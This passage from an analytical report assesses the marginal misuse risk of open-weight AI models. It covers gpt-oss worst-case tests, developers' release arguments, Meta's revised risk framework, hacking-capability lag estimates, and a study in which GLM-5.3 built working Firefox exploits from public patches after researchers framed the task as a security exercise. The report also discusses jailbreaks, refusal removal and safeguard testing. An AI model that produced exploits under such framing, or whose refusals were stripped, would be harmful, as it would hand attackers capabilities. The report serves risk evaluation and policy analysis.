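Some differences between the models are no larger than the error in the tests. Wallace and colleagues give confidence intervals several percentage points wide for some results. SecureBio's molecular biology test has 200 questions, so two models that each had about a 46% chance of answering any question correctly would score 5 or more points apart about a third of the time. This rough calculation treats their answers as independent, and the true error is probably somewhat smaller because both models face the same questions. Still, a lead of 3 to 5 points on one such test is weak evidence that one model is more capable.

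Most of the tasks are harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back. The main exception is the long-answer test, but it does little to distinguish the models because they all score far above the experts' 20% or so once they stop refusing. OpenAI defines its High threshold by how much a model helps novices, but it compared the models with scientists who hold doctorates and did not test novices with and without a model. Unlike Meta's human trials, the study therefore measured differences in capability, and misuse uplift has to be inferred from them.

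Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run a model. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, uses about 5 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. R1-0528 is an update of a model with 671 billion parameters. Two models with equal scores might not be equally useful to an attacker with little money, and Wallace and colleagues list ease of use and fine-tuning among the factors they did not measure. They also did not run the worst-case tests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

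### What outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the method before the release, along with SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The three made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. As a result, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, created a troubleshooting test whose answers were not online, and replaced an outdated virology test.

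OpenAI rejected a reviewer's suggestion to add another baseline by scoring closed models with their refusals counted as zero. This would have shown how much an open model could offer someone whose requests closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious requests. That is a reasonable objection to the proposed calculation, but it doesn't settle how much an open model would help such a person.

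METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six most urgent recommendations. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI answered that it reached such decisions through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share the thresholds or the reasons for them. This is a serious gap because o3 had already exceeded the expert score on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. Readers can't check the conclusion that o3 and gpt-oss were below the threshold without knowing how much weight OpenAI gave to ProtocolQA.

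METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR about actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on the thresholds, but it did not change its conclusions.

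### The release decision and later models

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the worst-case versions did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, but that the paper did not aim to reach a final judgment on the model's risk. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* no longer mentions the decision in its abstract and instead states that the results led the researchers to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

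These scores describe models from the middle of 2025. By April 2026, SecureBio had found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert human scores on its knowledge tests. A later OpenAI model did better than every earlier one on three of four such tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Open models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, have also improved, and gpt-oss is now one of the models that attackers already have. A developer repeating OpenAI's comparison today would need a new set of comparison models, and would have a stronger reason to give them the same worst-case training as its own model.

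## What developers wrote when they released models or set safety policies

OpenAI named the open models it compared with gpt-oss and published their scores. Other developers have since made the same kind of argument with less data, or published weights on different grounds. Their release statements and safety policies show which baseline each company accepted, but are weaker evidence of how dangerous a model is, because each company was writing about its own products.

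### Thinking Machines' case for Inkling

Thinking Machines, the American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling accepts text, images and sound, and uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token. The company concluded in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) that the model posed no risk of "material uplift" beyond what the open-weight ecosystem already offered. It therefore used open-weight models in general as its baseline, rather than any particular one.

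Sixteen days after releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the decision to release it depended mainly on whether its weights would add to the risk from models that people could already download. The company relied on three kinds of evidence.

The company's internal tests of Inkling covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, the ability to use that knowledge, and a broad range of harmful requests. Another test paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The company found Inkling similar to other open-weight models in every area.

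Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI simulated conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage. Only FAR.AI was assigned to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Finally, the company fine-tuned Inkling to estimate its worst-case capabilities and tested versions whose refusals it had suppressed. Critics of Meta had asked for this kind of test in 2024. From all three sources, it concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

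The scores in the model card support part of this conclusion. Inkling was behind the best open models on most general tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 29.7%, against 40.1% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. But general ability is an unreliable guide to dangerous ability. R1 had roughly matched o1 in general reasoning and still did poorly on Anthropic's tests about pandemic pathogens. The card has no scores on weapons or hacking for Inkling or its rivals, and the company doesn't specify how much added risk would be "material".

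The card does include results for two tests of safeguards. A higher score means that the model responded more safely.

| Model | Adversarial requests (FORTRESS) | Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 77.6% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 65.6% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 54.1% | 99.5% |
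| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.0% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.5% |

On FORTRESS, Inkling did slightly better than Nemotron and much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All the models scored above 98% on StrongREJECT, too close to distinguish them. Both benchmarks tested Inkling with its safety training in place. Thinking Machines acknowledged that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play. It called this typical of open-weight models and recommended that developers add a filter such as Llama Guard.

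Thinking Machines did not treat its comparison as enough to justify release. It called a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", because a model with no new abilities could still make existing ones easier to use. It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customization or its accessibility might have that effect. The card's figures are least helpful on audio. The only rival with scores on its three audio tests is Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, so readers can't use them to compare Inkling with other open models.

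Accessibility is easier to judge. The full model needs at least two terabytes of graphics memory, and a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. Few individuals own this equipment, although people can rent it.

The company also argued that safe release depends on how well society can defend itself. By this reasoning, a model too risky to publish today might become safe once defences improve, and the comparison with existing open models is one of several conditions for release. The company proposed widening access in stages, from monitored use on a company's servers to hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

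Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Kimi K2.5 is also one of the models in Inkling's comparison table.

### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month. In the meantime, as Mistral announced with the preview, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with less moderation and expanded hacking abilities. This resembles the staged access that Thinking Machines recommends.

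When Mistral released the weights, it announced that it was "advancing the frontier of open models in agentic coding and cybersecurity". Thinking Machines could argue that Inkling added little misuse risk because it was behind other open models. A company that advertises a lead in cybersecurity can't easily argue that its model adds no risk there, since attackers as well as defenders can use its skill at finding flaws.

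Mistral's own chart shows a smaller advance than its announcement suggests. On an index that measures how well models find, reproduce and patch software flaws, Large 4 scored 51%. Two Chinese open-weight models scored higher, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. These scores would have supported an argument that releasing Large 4 added little risk beyond that of existing models, but Mistral used them to promote Large 4's value to defenders.

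Mistral compared how often five open models refused malicious requests about hacking. Mistral Large 4 refused 96.6%, Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma 4 31B 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. Large 4 is therefore the least likely of the five to help a casual user with such a request, but the comparison doesn't cover modified copies of the models.

Mistral's comparison with closed models is more directly relevant to marginal risk. In one test, a model must reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it. Large 4's preview version scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral presented this as an advantage for defenders, who often must prove a flaw is real before they can fix it. It added that attackers increasingly jailbreak the closed models anyway.

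Both points are reasonable, but they don't show how much the release adds to the risk. Large 4 will do work that the leading closed models decline, without a jailbreak. The added risk depends on how easily attackers can jailbreak the closed models, and Mistral gave no figures on how often such jailbreaks succeed.

Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December and compared its performance with that of seven other open-weight models and five closed ones. Ergo scored highest of the open models on Amazon's private software engineering tasks, with 65.4% against 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also beat GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, which scored 55.3%. The comparison covers coding, science and professional work but includes no test of dangerous capabilities, so it can't show whether Ergo is dangerous or whether it adds more risk than existing open models.

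The developers' choices of open models for comparison have changed quickly:

| Release | Open models in the comparison | What the developer compared |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | Dangerous capabilities in biology |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General ability and safeguards |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Beam and others | Coding, security work and refusals |
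| Ergo, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open, Beam, Inkling 2 Small, Nemotron 3 Ultra | Coding, science and professional work |

Llama 3.1 405B appears in none of these comparisons, and R1 appears only in OpenAI's, which used an updated version of the model. Nemotron 3 Ultra is the only model in both the Inkling and the Ergo comparisons, which were less than five months apart. The "existing open-weight models" that Thinking Machines wrote of in July were a different group from those that existed in December. Anyone who wants to check such a claim later needs to know which models the developer tested and when.

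Most of the models in the later comparisons are Chinese. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that without Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one in October 2026. Although that ranking concerns general ability, it means that a Western developer with a weaker model can usually point to a more capable Chinese one that is already public.

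Outside evidence about the safety of these models is limited. The cloud company Ubicloud observed that closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8 come with detailed safety reports, while independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist". In its own comparison, Opus 4.8 withstood automated attacks much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The open models often put forbidden content in their visible reasoning even when they withheld it from their final answers, as DeepSeek had found with R1. The tests by CAISI and FAR.AI mainly measured safeguards, not how much a new release adds to an older one.

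The developers' own documents can be sparse too. In April 2026, the European Open Source AI Index (2026) listed no paper for Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, and described its model card as mainly covering how to run the model. That description may be a mistake, because the index's link to the card leads to a different company's model.

### How Meta changed its definition of a new danger

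Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta says the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on high-end Apple desktop computers (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Chen reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and found that it met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework (*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026). Meta kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

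The framework Meta applied has changed since it was first published on 3 February 2025, two weeks after R1's release. Version 1.1, dated the same day, covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, immediate or irreversible, and "net new" (Meta, 2025). Version 2, published on 7 April 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps these four criteria but redefines "net new" and changes several related provisions.

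| Provision | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome is "net new" if people can't yet bring it about | "with existing tools and resources" | "with existing tools and resources but without access to general-purpose AI" |
| Main test of a dangerous model | It would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario | It could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Baseline for the cost of a cyberattack | The price of services on the black market | What is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" |
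| Response to a "high" rating | Do not release | Deploy only with safeguards that lower the risk to "moderate" |
| Control group in an uplift study | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | The same |

The earlier definition of "net new" doesn't mention AI. But Meta's glossary in the same document lists existing AI models among the "existing resources" available to a control group. On the most natural reading, a model that anyone can download is an existing tool.

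Suppose another company's open-weight model already allows small groups with little training to make a known chemical weapon, and Meta has trained an equally capable model. Under version 1.1, this outcome would no longer be "net new", because people could already bring it about with existing tools, so it would fall outside the framework. Meta's model would also not "uniquely enable" the attack. Version 1.1 defines that phrase to cover only scenarios that "would not occur without this particular model", and this one could occur with the other company's model.

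Under version 2 of its framework, Meta has to ask whether the same groups could make the weapon without any general-purpose AI. They couldn't, so the outcome stays within the framework whichever models are public. Llama 3.1 405B and R1 are general-purpose AI, so neither they nor any later open model can raise the baseline for "net new" outcomes. Meta then has to judge whether its own model could be a "material factor" in an attack, which is how it defines a substantial contribution. A model can be a material factor even if an attacker could have used another one.

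Meta also changed which models the framework covers. The glossary of version 1.1 defined frontier AI as only those models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, although the introduction also included models that match them. Version 2 covers any model that is likely to be at least as advanced as one Meta has already judged capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe, and any model that Meta trains with at least 10^26 calculations. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, a little over a third of that amount.

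Existing models can still affect the result if Meta runs an uplift study as its glossary describes, because the control group can use them. In the hypothetical case, participants with the other company's model would do as well as those with Meta's, and the measured uplift would be about zero. The new definition would keep the outcome on Meta's list, but the experiment could still find no added danger. Meta could avoid this by adding a group without AI, but version 2 doesn't require one.

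The phrase "absent Frontier AI capabilities" in the wording on cyberattacks is also a problem, because Meta's glossary defines "Frontier AI" more narrowly than ordinary usage does. The glossary limits the term to a new or substantially modified model that Meta itself is developing. Under that definition, the baseline excludes only Meta's new model, and attackers in the comparison could still use R1 or any other existing system. In the ordinary sense, the baseline would exclude every company's leading models. The "net new" criterion uses the broader phrase "general-purpose AI", which doesn't have this problem.

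Meta reduced the importance of these comparisons by adding some fixed thresholds. In hacking, a model counts as "moderate or lower" risk if, given ten attempts at each simple exercise, it solves fewer than 75% in every category. A model that does better must take harder tests, and Meta rates it "high" until it has completed them. Other companies' releases don't affect the 75% figure. Meta gives Cybench as an example of the simple exercises, and Mistral reports that the preview of Large 4 solved 93% of the Cybench exercises. Under Meta's rules, a model with that score would need the harder tests before release.

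Version 2 also sets stricter testing conditions for open models. Before publishing weights, Meta commits to fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks to estimate the upper limit of its abilities, which it had not done in the 2024 human trials. When judging whether safeguards are strong enough, it must also assume that attackers can retrain the model. Refusals alone would therefore be a poor basis for publishing the weights of a model that rates "high" without safeguards.

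Both versions require Meta to compare a new model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies'. Meta uses this comparison, which is separate from the baseline for harm, to predict what a model will be able to do, track its progress during training and decide which tests to run. Under version 1.1, Meta also considered the safeguards on existing models in the class when choosing its own, so it could in principle have used other companies' weak safeguards to justify weak ones of its own. Version 2 drops that wording, but Meta still uses the class to judge which safeguards are applicable.

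Meta now also promises to test the reference class for capabilities, refusals and behavioural tendencies, and to publish the results in a "preparedness report" for each frontier release. Readers could then see how much a model adds to existing ones, although Meta bases its risk rating on other evidence. That would be more informative than a bare statement that a model adds nothing material.

Meta did not explain why it changed the "net new" criterion. Its change log describes the new thresholds and the new definition of frontier AI but omits the six added words, even though Meta promised in the framework to justify modifications. Meta may have been deliberately responding to the spread of open models or clarifying what it had always meant, but the edit has the same effect on the baseline in either case.

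### Baselines in other companies' policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had excluded recent AI from the baselines for their biological thresholds before Meta changed its wording. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as of that December. OpenAI's "High" threshold measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a baseline without generative AI.

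Neither Llama 3.1 405B nor R1 existed in 2021, so OpenAI's threshold doesn't become easier to satisfy when a company publishes a better open model. In the invented example from earlier, the new model's uplift was 6 points over the web and 2 points over the older open model. If another developer then publishes an equally good model, the uplift over the best open alternative falls to zero, but the uplift over the web stays at 6 points.

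OpenAI's 2021 baseline is stable, but it makes experiments less realistic because evaluators can't give a control group the web as it was in 2021. The baseline also includes some AI, since early language models such as GPT-3 were already available that year.

OpenAI nevertheless used current open models as a baseline in its study of gpt-oss. The two baselines are compatible because the 2021 baseline is meant to identify a dangerous model, while the comparison with R1-0528 helps show whether people could already download a similar one.

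Other companies' thresholds are less specific. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons, in the version METR examined, is whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them. It doesn't specify what else those people are assumed to have. Microsoft gives a low rating to a model that provides only information that is already public, but its wording doesn't make clear whether that includes answers anyone can get from a downloaded model.

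The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, found a similar ambiguity across the industry. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that most published thresholds depend on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise "compared to other available resources", which could include open models. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". That is close to Meta's earlier "net new" criterion. If existing tools include open models, a danger would matter less under such a framework once another developer had made it widely available.

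METR's comparison of twelve companies' safety policies included none from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.AI or Mistral, which develop many of the leading open-weight models. Z.AI has since published a risk management framework with Concordia AI. Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, had a policy, but METR did not count it among the nine with capability thresholds. Amazon's policy had thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research. A company with such thresholds can assess a release without relying on what its rivals have published.

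### What happens when a rival releases a dangerous model

A company with a fixed threshold can still respond to its rivals. The 2025 policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to change its safeguards in response to what other developers did.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

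A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another company passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then be adding only a small amount of risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind warned more broadly in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

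These provisions let developers consider marginal risk even where their policies' thresholds may exclude it. A model would still count as dangerous under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but OpenAI could apply weaker safeguards if a comparable model were already available without them. OpenAI's conditions limit such reductions more than Google DeepMind's general statement does.

R1 probably would not have been a reason to use such a provision, since Anthropic judged that the model created no materially new national security risk. A more capable open-weight model could provide a stronger reason. Developers can't monitor private copies, so an open-weight model that crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold would almost certainly lack safeguards comparable to those on a closed model. OpenAI could then cite that model as grounds for relaxing its own safeguards.

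## Measurements of the open-weight frontier and of harm since DeepSeek-R1

How soon an open-weight model might cross such a threshold depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Since R1's release, evaluators' estimates of this lag have ranged from three to ten months. There is much less evidence about the harm people have done with open models.

### How evaluators measure the lag

An evaluator chooses a set of tasks, finds the date when each group of models first reached a given score, and subtracts:

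lag at a score = date an open-weight model first reached it − date a closed model first reached it

Epoch AI measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the most capable models on average. The gap was about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it estimated that the average gap since January was four months, or 8 points.

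These two figures don't show that the lag grew, because the scores are uncertain. R1-0528 scored 139.6 in the October 2025 edition of the index and 142.2 in the May 2026 edition. Its error range in the later edition, 139.2 to 148.2, is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. Some of that error probably affects all the models alike, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the range suggests, but a difference of one month is still small.

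The formula works only for scores that an open model has already reached. When a closed model scores well above every open model, nobody can yet say how long open models will take to match it.

### The UK's measurements of hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

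AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to some that typically need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

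AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. The one it describes most fully is a company's network, where an attack takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. On this network, the published range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was further behind.

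AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task. The networks have no active defenders, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI allowed 20 times as much text per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

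However, the price of the same amount of text varies widely between models. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of DeepSeek's model for the price of one Opus run. A test that gave each model the same dollar budget might therefore find a shorter lag.

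### How the choice of tasks changes the answer

In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. This agreed with AISI's result for short tasks. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it.

Results on CAISI's individual tests differ even more. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the newer Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, so GPQA alone would show no lag behind Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test. The private tests are the better guide because GPQA scores are now too high to separate the models.

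Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, gave contradictory results within hacking itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained it specifically to find software flaws. In the company's own tests, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, the model was level with the best closed models at finding flaws but far behind at exploiting them:

| Model | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Building attacks on hardened software (ExploitBench) |
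|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | not given | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | not given | 24.4% |

An attacker needs both abilities. Epoch AI built a separate hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached on this index six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but the difference may come from the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on identifying mistakes in photos of furniture assembly, a task with no obvious value for misuse.

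The amount of computing that testers allow can matter more than the lag itself. The security group Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by the length of task a model can do, counted in human working time. The Decoder reports its finding that open models trailed by 5.7 months. But GPT-5.3-Codex went from tasks of 3.1 hours to tasks of 10.5 hours when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. Lyptus also estimated that the best models' task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth:

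log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months of progress

Giving the larger budget only to the closed models could almost triple the measured lag, and giving it only to the open models might make them appear to be ahead.

Evaluators also have to decide which closed models to count. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected organisations. Epoch AI found it was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking ability. AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at developing attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

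None of these estimates covers biology. AISI says its hacking results can't be used to infer other abilities, and CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model answered, not its knowledge of biology. The closest substitute is Anthropic's private testing in 2025, which suggested that DeepSeek was much further behind in biology than in general reasoning, a difference that a single lag estimate for "open models" would have hidden.

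### Where the two releases fall on the trend

Epoch AI's October 2025 scores allow the same subtraction for earlier models:

| Open-weight model | Release | Score | Earlier closed model with a higher score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 128.1 | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.4) | 2.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 132.3 | o1-preview, September 2024 (134.6) | 3.4 months |
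| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 139.6 | o1, December 2024 (140.6) | 5.3 months |

The original R1 presumably scored between V3, with which it shares a base model, and R1-0528. If it scored above the smaller o1-mini, which had 136.8 points, it was about one month behind o1, but if it scored lower, it was about four months behind o1-mini. The estimated lag depends this much on R1's score because closed models improved in steps, with one release in September and another in December.

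Llama 3.1 405B was unusually close to the best closed models. In a table Epoch AI published, it scored 2 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top closed model listed, while Epoch AI later estimated the average gap at 7 points. But its lead over earlier open models was modest, at 2.6 points over Qwen2 72B, which Alibaba had released the month before.

DeepSeek's reasoning models contributed to faster gains among open models. Open models gained 4.3 points in the five months from Llama 3.1 405B to V3, then 7.3 points in the five months from V3 to R1-0528. Closed models had made a similar gain earlier, rising 10.6 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. OpenAI had therefore shown that reasoning could improve performance before DeepSeek released R1.

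Another way to judge a release is by how soon a different developer matched it. Mistral's November 2024 version of Large 2 scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 405B four months after Meta's release, and used little more than half the training computation. DeepSeek-V3 followed a month later with less than a tenth of Llama's computation. In Epoch AI's newer scores, R1-0528 lost its lead after only two months to a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored 3.6 points higher.

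This suggests that if Meta and DeepSeek had kept these models closed, similar ones would have been available within months. However, the later models were not independent of the earlier ones, which weakens the estimate. DeepSeek had published its training method and allowed anyone to train on R1's outputs, which may have helped competitors catch up. Without R1, the next open reasoning model might have taken longer.

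R1 was released during the period when AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability. AISI doesn't name the open models it tested then, but the long lag is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the original R1 was poor at hacking challenges. Open models' hacking ability has since increased by more than either release contributed. On Cybench, Llama 3.1 405B solved fewer than 10% of the exercises and R1-0528 solved 25%, while the preview of Mistral's Large 4 solved 93% in October 2026. Different testers produced these scores, but variation in their methods is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

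Llama 3.1 405B and R1 look more like prominent points on a rising trend than breaks in it, although Anthropic estimates that R1 cut the US lead over China to six months. *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 lecture (Lambert, 2026), places the two among more than a dozen key open-weight releases since early 2023.

### What people have done with open models

The clearest harm from open-weight AI is still sexual images made of people without their consent. Little public evidence ties a serious cyberattack or a biological plot to Llama 3.1 405B or R1.

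The smaller number of documented cases for open models could reflect less misuse or simply less detection. Some of the best-known accounts of criminals and spies hacking with AI agents come from Anthropic, which found them by monitoring how customers used its closed models. No company can monitor a private copy of R1. Investigators may recover an attacker's software or find traces of a model in it, but often they will see only the attack.

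Reports can also confuse open software with open weights. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an automated news digest, says that Microsoft blamed a group aligned with China for an attack linked to the software company ConnectWise. The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open framework for AI hacking agents, against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts, and sometimes gained privileged access within three hours. If this is right, it is a case of harm from AI-assisted hacking. But a framework directs a model, which can often be either open or closed, so the use of ARTEX doesn't show which kind the attackers chose.

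Defenders use open models too. The hosting site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated. One successful defence shows that open models can help defenders, but not whether they help attackers more.

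### What GLM-5.3 did to Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) gives stronger evidence about what an attacker could do. The experiment gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each tested version of the Firefox browser came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker could have used these attacks to read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

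Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and it never refused. They reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though the researchers warn that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

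Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with few resources. The $1,000 figure leaves out most of what they spent. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A real attacker wouldn't need all of that, but might need more skill than the $1,000 figure suggests.

The experiment shows that people can now download a model capable of this work. It doesn't measure how much GLM-5.3 added to the baseline, because the published summary gives no results for an older open model such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It also isn't a case of observed harm, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders.

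### The October 2026 disclosures

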